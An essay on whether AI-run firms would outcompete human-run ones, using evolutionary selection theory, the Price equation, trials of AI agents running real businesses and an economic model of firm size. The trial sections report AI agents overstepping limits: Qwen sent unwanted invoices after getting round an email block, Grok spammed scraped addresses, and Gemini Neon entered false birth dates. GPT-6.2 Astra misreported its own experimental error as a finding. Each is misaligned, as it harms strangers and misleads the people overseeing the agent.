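# Would AI-run organisations displace human-run ones? Selection, drift and competition between firms and agencies

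## What does it mean for one kind of organisation to displace another?

An organisation is AI-run when AI systems make its operating decisions, such as what to buy, what to charge, whom to hire and which orders to take. As of December 2026 a few such businesses exist, most of them small, while people run many millions. Whether AI-run organisations would displace human-run ones is partly an economic question about which kind can sell at the lower price, and partly a question about how populations change. Biologists have a well-developed theory of how one type comes to outnumber another, and economists have borrowed from it for decades, so discussions of firms often use terms like selection, drift and heredity.

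### Who runs it and who owns it

A human-run organisation is a firm or public agency in which people make the operating decisions, whatever tools they use. In an AI-run organisation, AI systems make those decisions, and in a mixed organisation both do. These types are called organisational forms.

Who owns an organisation is a separate question from who runs it. Fama and Jensen's *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983) distinguishes a firm's residual claimants, who receive whatever is left once it has paid everyone else, from the people who make its decisions. It also divides decisions into four steps: initiation (proposing something), ratification (approving it), implementation and monitoring. Shareholders in a large listed company hold the residual claim and delegate nearly all of this decision-making. If AI systems replaced the company's managers, the operator would change, but the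 same shareholders would collect the profits.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose the "A-corp" (short for algorithmic corporation), a legal entity that humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. Arbel and colleagues note that Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies, requires directors to be natural persons, so a company there must have people on its board even if AI systems run it in practice. Such a company is still AI-run if its directors leave the operating decisions to those systems.

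The line between mixed and AI-run is harder to draw. *AI is the Strategy* (2025) describes a stage at which AI proposes and acts while people set objectives and intervene only in exceptional cases, and a later stage, the "autonomous business model", at which people keep only high-level oversight and rarely intervene. Fama and Jensen's steps suggest a rough test. An organisation is mixed if a person still approves some of the ordinary purchases and prices, and AI-run if AI systems both propose and approve them and people only review the results. Some cases will be hard to classify, because a manager who could intervene but never does looks much like one who has no say.

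An organisation with human staff can still count as AI-run. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs, a start-up that puts AI agents in charge of real businesses, has a shop in San Francisco where an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs speaks of zero human "decision-makers", although people do the physical work and Andon Labs is their formal employer. The shop is AI-run if the test is who makes the decisions, but it would be mixed if the test were headcount. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) uses headcount to sort firms in its economic model of competition between humans and AI. A firm in that model is a list of the people and AI copies that work in it, so "AI-only" is a stricter category than "AI-run".

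### Replacement and conversion

Suppose the AI-run share of an industry's output rises from 10% to 15%. The totals alone don't show whether this happened through replacement or conversion. In replacement, AI-run firms grow faster than human-run ones, fail less often or start up in greater numbers. In conversion, existing human-run firms hand their operating decisions to AI systems.

Replacement and conversion have different causes. AI-run firms replace human-run ones through competition only if they do better at something that affects growth or survival. Conversion only requires the owners or managers of existing firms to choose it, which they might do because it is profitable, because a consultant recommends it or because they fear that their rivals will convert. A firm that converts also keeps its customers, licences and brand, while one that is outcompeted may lose them all.

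*Untangling the Conceptual Issues Raised in Reydon and Scholz's Critique* (Dollimore, 2013) recounts how the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman, who developed organisational ecology (the study of organisations as populations with birth and death rates), asked whether organisations change mainly through adaptation or through "selection and replacement". They chose the second because of inertia. They argued that organisations are too rigid and slow to remake themselves, so new forms arrive mostly in new organisations. Later work in the field gave change inside existing organisations about as much weight as replacement. It is unclear how strong inertia would be in the case of AI. Handing decisions to software may be easier than an ordinary reorganisation, or harder, since the managers who would have to approve it would lose their jobs.

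Imas and colleagues produce both routes in one model, depending on which AI skill improves. They separate competence, which raises output per worker, from coordination, which helps maintain output per worker as the firm grows. In one run, they hold AI coordination at 0.96, just under the human coordinators' 0.97, and raise AI competence from 3 to 3.4 on the model's scale. A mixed firm gradually reduces its human specialists from 4.58 (the model allows fractions of a worker) to zero and becomes AI-only. In the other run, AI competence stays at 4 and AI coordination rises from 0.80. Human specialist employment stays at twelve until coordination reaches about 0.85, when AI-only production becomes cheaper than human-only production, the human-only firms disappear, and specialist employment drops to zero.

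So in this model conversion is gradual, while replacement happens abruptly at a threshold level of capability. The model doesn't show how long replacement would take, because it compares equilibria, in which every firm has already adjusted. Long contracts and loyal customers could spread the change over a decade.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes something close to conversion with no replacement in it. Several identical firms each choose what fraction of their workforce to replace with AI. Automating is a dominant strategy, meaning that each firm does better by it whatever the others do. When every task is equally easy to automate, all of them replace their entire workforce, even though all would earn higher profits if they held back together. Because the firms are identical and move in step, none gains share from another. (The model is about jobs. It describes conversion in the strict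 sense only if the operating decisions go over to AI along with the jobs.)

### Selection, heredity and drift

Selection is a change in the share of a form caused by the form's effect on growth, survival or copying. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave the standard statement of its requirements. Members of a population must vary, the variants must survive or reproduce at different rates, and offspring must resemble their parents in the traits that cause those differences. He argued that anything meeting these conditions can evolve, from molecules to whole populations of animals. According to *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026), researchers still generally accept these conditions, and most objections concern the role of chance.

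The first condition holds once some firms are AI-run. Whether the second holds is an empirical question, because there is no selection between AI-run and human-run firms if they grow and fail at the same rates. The third condition is heredity, the degree to which new organisations resemble those they were copied or descended from. Lewontin left the mechanism open, so inheritance can be cultural as well as genetic. But there must be a mechanism, and Dollimore concedes to the critics of organisational ecology that the field never specified one. Heredity is high when a chain opens a branch with the same software and rulebook, and lower when a founder leaves a firm and builds a rival from memory. For a firm that continues and expands, heredity means staying the same type from one year to the next.

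Selection can occur without scarcity. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and the strain that divides faster becomes a larger share of the population. Similarly, AI-run firms could gain share of an expanding market while every human-run firm in it grows. Selection also does not imply improvement. Hodgson and Knudsen (2006) point out in *The Nature and Units of Social Selection* that selection would still occur if a dictator eliminated the most efficient firms.

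Drift is a change in a form's share that is due to chance rather than to any advantage the form has. Hodgson and Knudsen contrast a wolverine, which tends to catch the less agile reindeer, with an avalanche that buries reindeer at random. Either can change the herd's average speed. Philosophers of biology disagree about how to describe the contrast, and even the definition of drift has become controversial, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift*. One camp, as Jeler's *Two kinds of drift?* describes it, holds that selection is "discriminate sampling" and drift is "indiscriminate sampling", two distinct processes. The other holds that they are two aspects of a single process. For firms, this dispute matters less than the practical question of whether the AI-run ones would come out ahead again if the same years could be rerun.

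A gap in growth rates is therefore evidence of selection, but not proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* adds that the competitors must share a common environment. Suppose AI-run firms cluster in software, and software firms grow by 20% a year whoever runs them. The AI-run share of the whole economy will rise even though being AI-run did not help those firms grow.

### The Price equation

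In 1970 George Price, a chemist who had turned to evolutionary theory, published an equation that splits any change in an average into a part due to selection and a part due to change within lineages. In the form that Andersen, in *Population Thinking and Evolutionary Economic Analysis*, gives for firms, it reads:

mean(w) × Δz = Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) + E(wᵢ Δzᵢ)

The subscript i marks a single firm. The trait zᵢ is 1 if the firm is AI-run and 0 if it is human-run, so the average of z is the AI-run share. A mixed firm could take a value in between, such as the fraction of operating decisions that its AI systems make. The reproduction coefficient wᵢ is one plus the firm's growth rate, so it is 1.2 for a firm that grows by 20% and 0 for a firm that closes. Mean(w) is the average of these coefficients. Δz is the change in the average trait across all firms, and Δzᵢ is the change in the trait within firm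 i. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when firms with a high z also tend to have a high w. E is an average. All the averages, including those inside the covariance, weight each firm by its size at the start.

Next year's average trait is E(wᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ)) divided by mean(w), because firms that grew now count for more. Subtracting this year's average, E(zᵢ), and multiplying through by mean(w) gives the covariance of wᵢ and zᵢ, which is E(wᵢzᵢ) − mean(w)E(zᵢ), plus E(wᵢΔzᵢ).

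Take 100 firms of equal size. Ten are AI-run and grow by 20% in a year, and 90 are human-run and grow by 5%. At the end of the year, 4% of the human-run firms become AI-run.

| | AI-run | Human-run | Total | AI-run share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 10 | 90 | 100 | 10% |
| After growth | 12 | 94.5 | 106.5 | 11.3% |
| After conversion | 15.78 | 90.72 | 106.5 | 14.8% |

Mean(w) is 1.065. The covariance is 0.0135, and dividing it by 1.065 gives a gain of 1.3 percentage points from replacement. The second term is 0.9 × 1.05 × 0.04 = 0.0378, and the same division gives 3.5 points from conversion. Conversion adds nearly three times as much to the AI-run firms' share as replacement does, even though the AI-run firms grow four times as fast and only one human-run firm in 25 converts. The human-run firms end the year slightly larger in total than they began it.

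That balance depends on the initial AI-run share. With two forms, the covariance equals s × p × (1 − p), where p is the AI-run share and s, the selection coefficient, is the gap in growth rates, here 0.15 per year. When almost all firms are of the same type, there is little variation, so p × (1 − p) is small and selection changes the share slowly. At the same growth and conversion rates, the selection and conversion terms are equal when the AI-run share is 28%. At a share of 50%, selection adds 3.3 points a year and conversion adds 1.9. In continuous time and without conversion, the selection term becomes the replicator equation, under which a form's share grows in proportion to its advantage over the average.

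The choice of weights also matters. If we count every firm equally, whatever its size, the AI-run share rises from 10% to 13.6%, entirely through conversion, because no firm opened or closed.

The equation is an identity, so it holds for any data and predicts nothing. Some critics have compared it to saying that a team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, replies that this is exactly what a person learning the game needs to know, and that the equation's use is to define selection in general terms. That seems right, but the user must still make two decisions that don't follow from the algebra.

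The first concerns luck in growth rates, which is counted in the covariance even though Andersen groups random drift with innovation and learning, which belong to the second term. Gardner removes luck from the covariance by interpreting w as expected growth, but nobody observes expected growth directly. Suppose nine of the ten AI-run firms grew by 5%, like everyone else, and the tenth grew by 155% through luck. The average growth of the AI-run firms is still 20% and the covariance is still 0.0135. With only ten firms, one firm's lucky year can look like an advantage of being AI-run.

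The other decision is which parent to assign each firm, since Gardner's derivation gives every member of the later population exactly one. The table above treats a converted firm as the descendant of its former self. But if a firm converted by copying an AI-run rival wholesale, it could be counted as the rival's offspring, which would move the 3.5 points into the covariance and leave the total at 14.8%. A start-up with no obvious parent raises the same difficulty. Andersen also applies the equation again within the second term, to capture selection among the plants or work groups inside a firm.

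### Rival expectations

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) is an early statement of the expectation that displacement will be rapid. The economic reasoning is older. Fama and Jensen hold that, unless government dictates otherwise, the form of organisation that survives in an activity is the one that supplies what customers want at the lowest price while covering its costs. If AI-run firms could do that across the economy, the selection term would be large and would push them towards fixation, where one form makes up the whole population.

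Another expectation is that human-run firms will hand over decisions to AI a few at a time. Mixed firms would become the norm, few would fail as a result, and most of the change would appear in the second term of the Price equation, which measures change within firms. The gradual path in Imas and colleagues' model follows this pattern, though it ends with a firm that has no human workers.

Those who expect lasting coexistence think the advantage will not extend to some markets, so the covariance will fall to zero before fixation. Imas and colleagues' model also allows for this. When AI coordination is good enough that a bigger firm is always more productive, a single giant AI firm takes over the large market, while human-only and mixed firms continue in a niche too small to reward that scale.

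## How well do AI-run businesses perform today?

Whether selection would favour AI-run firms depends on how they perform against human-run ones. The direct evidence so far comes from small trials, in which most of the businesses lost money. A typical business had less than about $1,000 and roughly three days to trade, although a shop and a café have been open for longer.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

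In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, released on December 5, 2026, three leading models each invented and ran five real online businesses. The models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business started with $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, a Stripe account for taking payments, web hosting, a browser and email. The rules banned unsolicited messages to potential customers and required easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours and a product that customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

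All fifteen businesses lost money.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 to $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 to $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 to $311 |

All fifteen businesses lost money, so a business that spent nothing would have beaten them all. Astra came first because it did the least. It spent $65 per business on advertising and applied the 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers. The ranking is also uncertain, since Astra's worst business lost more money than four of Fable's five businesses did.

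Fable is the more informative case because it made sales. Nearly all of its revenue came from two of its five businesses, one selling same-day funeral programmes ($338) and the other writing energy-code permit reports for builders ($316). But its revenue and losses together imply that it spent about $1,711 across all five, or $156 per sale, while the average sale brought in $63.

All twelve sales in the trial came through Google Ads. According to Faisal, 1.7% of clicks on Fable's ads led to a purchase, against about 4% for a typical human-run site. At 4%, with the same clicks and prices, Fable would have made about $1,640 in sales and nearly broken even. This calculation is rough because it assumes the extra orders would have cost nothing to fulfil and compares three-day-old sites with sites in general. Still, it fits Andon Labs' conclusion that the models cannot yet run a profitable business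 alone but are getting close.

These losses exclude the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs did not publish. In an AI-run firm, that cost replaces managers' wages.

### Finding customers

A trial that Bottleneck Labs ran a few months earlier did include the cost of running the models. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each had $300, a computer, a bank account and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. Together they spent about $360 of their capital, and running them cost another $2,800, or $400 per model. If the businesses in Andon Labs' trial cost a similar amount to run, their average loss of $183 would more than triple. The models and set-ups differed, so this shows only that leaving out running costs could matter a great deal.

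The seven models earned nothing from customers. Between them they attracted 11 genuine visitors and sent 2,797 emails. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 offered to audit public code repositories, and when email providers limited and then blocked its messages, it switched to Stripe, which emails invoices on a seller's behalf. It billed strangers $12,350 for audits they had not ordered. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from the forum Hacker News and advertised a résumé-rewriting service to the job seekers so often that one recipient started a public thread about it. Bottleneck Labs halted both agents and cancelled the invoices. Almost every agent chose to sleep most of the time, and Meta's Muse slept for over 40 hours straight.

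These businesses all started from nothing, but in an earlier trial, Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took over a phone app that already had 61 users. The model had $350 and 24 hours. It made some useful changes to the code, then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach new users. It couldn't post on Reddit or Product Hunt, a site for launching new products, and login errors kept it from buying ads from Apple or Meta.

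Eventually it paid a testing service $99.50 for 50 testers and set up the campaign to give them an incentive to buy the app. It also changed the price six times in the last 12 hours and ended by making the app free. The app gained five users and no new revenue. Bottleneck Labs puts the total loss at $447.

The fake customers and the price changes were the result of bad judgement. But the model also met obstacles that a person would not have met, such as checks designed to keep bots out, and some that would have stopped anyone. One of its payment cards, for example, failed because the bank's card-issuing system was broken. The same model could therefore probably have done better with working accounts. In Andon Labs' later trial, where the models could buy Google advertisements, Fable did find customers, though it spent too much to get them.

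### A shop, a café and some vending machines

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease for a shop in San Francisco and let Luna, an AI agent, decide what to do with the space, according to blooloop's *Andon Market*. The shop can attract passers-by, so Luna doesn't have to find every customer online. Luna posted job listings and interviewed applicants by phone. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post written 13 days in, Luna reported growing revenue, consignment deals with suppliers and a new book club, but also complained that some vendors had stopped replying and some tools didn't work.

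Luna added that novelty brings people in only once. This makes early sales figures hard to interpret. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covers Andon Labs' café in Stockholm after just two weeks, when many customers may have come to see a café run by an AI agent. If half the cafés in Stockholm were AI-run, nobody would visit one for that reason. Part of any advantage these businesses have could therefore disappear as the AI-run share rises.

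*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of some odd purchases by Mona, the AI agent in charge of the café. In the first week of ordering, Mona bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff pointed this out, it suggested a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. Fresh tomatoes were spoiling too quickly, so it ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them. These mistakes were cheap, and Mona had staff on site who knew what a kitchen could do and caught them.

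Andon Labs' vending machines have a longer record. In 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic ran Project Vend, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office while people restocked the shelves. According to Anthropic, Claudius lost money, once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic and Andon Labs changed several things for a second phase, so it is hard to credit any difference in the results to a single change.

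Newer agents seem harder to fool. When Fortune tested an Andon Labs vending agent called Vendo in 2026, an editor forged a letter on hotel stationery that told it to treat a request as officially approved. Vendo rejected it. It also refused when a Fortune employee asked it to shut itself down and return control to a human, though whether that was a fault is debatable, since the employee didn't work for Andon Labs. Vendo did lose track of several orders when dozens of requests came in at once.

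Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports seven machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, with more than $14,000 in sales. AI agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers. The sales figure doesn't show whether the machines made a profit, and people who work in AI may be unusually willing to buy a snack from an AI agent.

### A simulated year

AI models get much better results in a simulation, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. Each model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a simulated year. It searches for suppliers, negotiates by email, moves stock and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

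Scores have risen with successive models. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,018, Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937 and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. GPT-6 Astra led the September 2026 table with $15,515. Andon Labs fitted a straight line to the record-setting scores and found that the record rose by about $822 a month. The best models keep using their tools at a steady rate throughout the year and find stock at good prices.

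GPT-5.6 Sol earned $9,619 here but nothing in either of Bottleneck Labs' trials, probably mainly because the simulation supplies the customers. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week, and the model never has to make people aware of the machine. So the benchmark mostly tests buying, pricing and keeping track of a business over a long period. Models have clearly improved at those tasks, but the real trials went wrong mostly in marketing, which the simulation leaves out.

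Leading models beat the human baseline in the original Vending-Bench but fall well short of the human estimate for the second version. IntuitionLabs reports that the original baseline was $844, while leading models of the time earned thousands. For the second version, *Vending-Bench 2*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 a year. GPT-6 Astra's balance is a quarter of that. If the best balance keeps rising by $822 a month, it will take almost five more years to reach the estimate. That projection may be too pessimistic, since GPT-6 Astra finished over $4,000 ahead of the next model.

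The two versions differ, so their figures aren't directly comparable. The $63,000 is also an estimate of what good play could achieve, and an average shopkeeper might fall far short of it. The average matters more for competition between firms, because an AI-run firm only has to beat its actual rivals.

Vending-Bench Arena is a version of the simulation in which several agents run competing vending machines at the same location. They get into price wars and can trade with each other. All the competitors are AI agents, so it doesn't test how AI-run businesses fare against human-run ones.

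### Ordinary office work

Running a firm also involves work that running a vending machine does not. Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, in five areas that included graphic design, short research reports and research planning (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, got roughly the information that a new employee would get, and had one attempt at each task without human help.

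The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. But Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that they would have rejected every output or sent it back for revision, so the score doesn't mean that 65% of the work is ready for automation. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too small a token budget (the amount of text they may produce), so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

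This sort of mistake is worrying in a manager. A person checking the experiment could fix the budget in a minute, but in an AI-run organisation the next decision would rest on the false finding. The 65% average therefore says little about how an organisation would do if AI systems made all of its decisions in sequence. (How well several agents can catch one another's mistakes is part of the question of coordination, which the economic model treats separately.)

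In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that these two newer models, like the other four tested, still didn't meet the employee standard. But Epoch AI dropped one task from the earlier test, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. If it continues task by task until it automates operating decisions too, it would become a mixed organisation through conversion, without losing customers to an AI-run rival.

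### What people still had to do

Every real business in these trials relied on human help. Much of it is easy to overlook because it came before the trials began, when the organisers provided the accounts.

- **Contracts and employment.** Andon Labs signed the leases for both the shop and the café, and it formally employs the shop's staff.
- **Banking and payments.** Andon Labs and Bottleneck Labs gave their agents bank accounts and Stripe accounts. When GPT-5.6 Sol tried to pay by bank transfer, it could not log in to the underlying account.
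- **Sign-up forms.** Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. Fable would not enter a false birth date, while Neon twice made one up.
- **Checks against bots.** GPT-5.6 Sol got permission to advertise its app on a patient forum, but a bot check stopped it from posting. It asked the forum's founder to post for it, and he agreed.
- **Physical work.** People restocked the vending machines and made the sandwiches. Andon Labs charged its vending agents a fee for help with ordering and restocking.

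Faisal describes the December trial as having no human help, but Astra filed 21 requests for help. Neon was the most independent of the three models, partly because it entered false information, so a comparison that only counted human interventions would count this behaviour in its favour.

The law requires a person for some of these steps, while others need one only because a website is designed for human users. The second kind could change quickly if banks and advertising platforms decided that AI agents were worth having as customers. Neither kind takes much time or stops an organisation from being AI-run.

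A little more help might make a large difference. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sales representatives about park and water projects before local governments invited bids. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, thought the plan would have been impressive from a team of MBA students. Fable's estimate of the chance of success was 20% to 40%.

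He stopped before the launch, partly because he feared the business would give customers poor value for their money. He guessed that a few hours of human work a week would be enough for a real attempt. That would probably make the business a mixed organisation. If he is right, mixed firms could become competitive some time before AI-run ones do.

### The missing comparison

None of the real-money trials included human-run businesses with the same capital, rules and deadline. Many human founders would also earn nothing in their first 77 hours. A new business usually pays for its website and advertising first and wins repeat customers later, so a three-day trial records most of the costs and little of the benefit. If people had lost $150 on average under the rules of Andon Labs' trial, Astra would have done better than people, and Fable and Neon worse. Without the actual human average, we can't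 tell from these trials whether the selection coefficient, the gap in growth rates between AI-run and human-run businesses, is positive or negative.

Taking over an established firm would avoid part of this problem. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) reports that the start-up Skyfall AI announced a plan in July 2026 to buy a small software or e-commerce company for up to $1 million and let its AI control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations. People would still handle legal duties, such as signing the purchase documents, setting up the bank account and filing taxes. Skyfall aims to double the company's revenue within six months and has promised to publish its failures as well as its successes.

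Even if Skyfall had bought a company on the day of the announcement, the six months would run until January 2027. Fable's results also illustrate a weakness in the target. An AI system can raise revenue by spending more to acquire customers than they are worth, so a company could double its sales and be closer to bankruptcy. Audited profits over several years would be much better evidence, ideally compared with those of similar companies that kept their human managers.

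## When could a firm of machines undersell a firm of people?

No trial has yet matched AI-run businesses against human-run ones, so economic theory is the best guide to when AI would win on price. A firm's cost per unit of output is roughly the cost of a worker divided by what that worker produces. In a firm of people, the cost of a worker is a wage. In a firm of AI copies, it is the computing needed to run one copy. A firm with no people can therefore undersell a firm with no AI when

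computing cost ÷ output per copy < wage ÷ output per person

The model by Imas and colleagues is mostly about the two output figures. In the model, the output of a person or an AI copy depends on colleagues as well as individual skill, so an AI system can beat the average person and still lose to a firm of people.

### The limit on firm size

The economist Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why one giant firm doesn't employ everyone. A larger firm can divide its work more finely, but its workers have more colleagues to coordinate with. Imas and colleagues give the example of a team that builds and documents a software product. Two people working side by side can both keep the whole design in mind. With twenty people in several subteams, meetings take more time, details get lost when work is handed over, and each subteam drifts towards its own goals.

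In the model, a firm with m workers has this output per worker:

L × e^(φm/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^c × 1/(1 + m)

L is the firm's competence. The exponential term is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly in small firms and then levels off. The number φ (phi) sets the size of that gain and equals 7/4 in the example. The term (1 + m)^c is the gain from workers building on one another's work, where c is the firm's average coordination. The last term is the loss from splitting attention among more colleagues.

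If c is below 1, the last two terms together shrink as the firm grows. Output per worker peaks where the gain from one more worker equals the loss:

m* = φ/(1 − c) − 1

The best size is 1.75/0.25 − 1 = 6 at a coordination of 0.75, 16.5 at 0.9 and 174 at 0.99. Above 1 there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker. Imas and colleagues call such an AI "supercooperative". Doubling competence would double output at every size, but it would not change the best size, because competence does not appear in the formula for the best size.

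They admit that the exact form of the output equation is "a little 'ad hoc'". Their general version keeps the threshold beyond which output per worker rises without limit, but the numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them from real firms.

People probably can't reach that threshold. Their attention and memory are limited, much of what they know is hard to put into words, and they have their own careers to look after. Copies of one AI model might escape these limits, since they could pass on their complete working notes and pursue the same objective.

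### How a human team can beat a better AI

The example economy has fourteen people. Six are coders, with a skill of 9 in coding and 1 in writing. Six are writers, with the same scores reversed. All twelve have a coordination of 0.75. The other two are coordinators, who score 1 on both tasks but have a coordination of 0.97.

A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average coding skill a and its average writing skill b, which is 2/(1/a + 1/b). A low value of either skill pulls this mean down sharply, so a coder working alone, with skills of 9 in coding and 1 in writing, has a competence of 1.8, although the ordinary average is 5. Six coders in one firm still have a competence of 1.8, and each produces 1.8 × 4.48 × 4.30 × 1/7, or about 5.0 units. A coder alone produces 3.6, and one in a firm of twelve produces 4.8.

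A firm of three coders and three writers does much better. Its members average 5 in each skill, so the firm's competence is 5 and each member produces 13.8 units, even though nobody's skills have improved.

The coordinators would score lowest on any test of individual skill, and one working alone would produce only 2.3 units. But when one joins each of the two balanced teams, total output rises from 165 to 182, more than eight units per coordinator.

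Suppose an AI system matches the average person, with a competence of 1.69 and a coordination of 0.78. Its copies work best in firms of about seven, where each produces 4.9 units. A member of a balanced human team produces 2.8 times as much, so AI-only firms can't undersell that team unless each member's wage is more than 2.8 times the cost of running a copy. With its coordination unchanged, the AI would need a competence of about 4.7 to match the team's output per worker. Tests that compare one AI system with one person would not show the team's advantage.

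### Four kinds of AI

Imas and colleagues then let firms sell in two markets. The large market can absorb any quantity that people alone could make, at a price of 0.3 per unit. The niche market takes at most 200 units, even if they are free. Running an AI copy costs 1. A person who works in neither market gets an outside wage of 0.25, and nobody works for less.

They compare four levels of AI. "Minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) at least matches the average person. Supercompetent AI beats everyone at coding and writing, while supercooperative AI has coordination above 1. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is both supercompetent and supercooperative.

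| | AI competence | AI coordination | Best size of AI-only firm | Specialist's wage | Coordinator's wage | People employed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | – | – | – | 4.15 | 2.41 | 14 |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | 7 | 2.90 | 1.30 | 14 |
| Supercompetent AI | 12 | 0.78 | 7 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 14 |
| Supercooperative AI | 1.69 | 1.60 | No limit | 0.41 | 0.25 | 13 |
| ASI | 12 | 1.05 | No limit | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 |

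Minimal AGI cuts wages without putting anyone out of work. Before AI, the fixed number of people limited output and kept the price at 0.3. AI copies have no such limit, and competition among AI-only firms brings the price down to their cost of 0.20.

With supercompetent AI, the specialists move to the niche market and the coordinators work with AI copies in the large market. Coordinators now earn more than specialists, because raising the output of very competent copies is worth more than coding well. AI-only firms remain small because the AI has not become better at coordinating.

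Supercooperative AI is no better at the tasks than the average person, but a single giant AI firm takes over the large market. Its cost per unit falls towards zero as it grows. About one of the two coordinators loses their job, because the AI no longer needs help with coordination. With ASI, both lose their jobs. Once the giant firm supplies everything that buyers want, its workforce can shrink, because further improvement lets it produce the same amount with fewer copies of the AI.

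### Comparative advantage and the outside wage

All twelve specialists remain employed in every row of the table, even when the AI is better than them at everything. A supercompetent copy in a firm of seven produces 35.2 units, two and a half times as much as a member of a balanced human team. The copy costs 1, so each unit costs 0.028. At that price, a member of the human team brings in 0.39, more than the outside wage of 0.25.

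Under comparative advantage, a person who is worse than AI at every task can still find work if their pay falls far enough to make up for it. But pay can't fall below the outside wage, and the specialists have already lost about 90% of their pay. With ASI, they are only 0.02 above the point where they would have no reason to stay. They would reach that point, bringing in no more than 0.25, if AI competence rose from 12 to roughly 19 with the same coordination. Imas and colleagues limit their result to AI that has just become superintelligent and don't consider what would happen to jobs as it improved further.

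The outside wage therefore matters as much as the AI's abilities. It is what people could get elsewhere, such as benefits or pay from another job. If AI lowered pay across the economy, people would have worse alternatives, and more of them would keep these jobs for less money. A generous basic income would make people better off, but human-only firms would have to pay more and would lose to AI sooner.

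### Why small markets can sustain human firms

An AI firm with coordination above 1 produces cheaply only when it is large, and it can only be large if it can sell what it makes. With ASI, a firm of 3.7 copies could supply the whole niche at a cost of 0.0195 per unit. A balanced human team paid the outside wage can still undersell it, because the team produces a unit for 0.0181. In the large market, a firm using the same AI can keep growing until no human team can match its price.

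The niche protects people only because it is small. By the same formulas, the AI firm could match the human team's cost if the niche were about a third larger. The protection also depends on each firm serving one market. If the giant firm could supply a thousand niches with the same AI workforce, the size of each would matter much less, just as a supermarket can sell fish in a town too small for a fishmonger. But the gains from scale might not carry over if every niche needed different knowledge.

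### Gradual and sudden job losses

In the runs that produced the gradual and sudden paths described earlier, Imas and colleagues raise the outside wage to 1, the cost of a copy, so people can't keep their jobs by accepting less than a copy costs.

On the gradual path, a mixed firm of eleven serves the niche. Its human members, who are balanced specialists, raise its competence because theirs is 5 and the AI's is 3, but they lower its coordination, which is 0.75 for them and 0.96 for the AI. As AI competence rises, people add less to the firm's competence but still lower its coordination, and the firm stops employing them when AI competence reaches about 3.30. Even this gradual path follows an episode of replacement, because human-only firms have already disappeared from the niche when the run begins.

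On the sudden path, AI competence stays below the human team's 5 and only coordination improves. At a coordination of 0.80, each copy produces 12.2 units. At about 0.85, each produces 13.8, the same as a member of the human team, and the best AI-only firm has about eleven copies. After any further improvement, the human-only firms close. People watching employment figures would get no warning of this, while those watching wages would get a little, since wages fall from 1.14 to 1 along the way.

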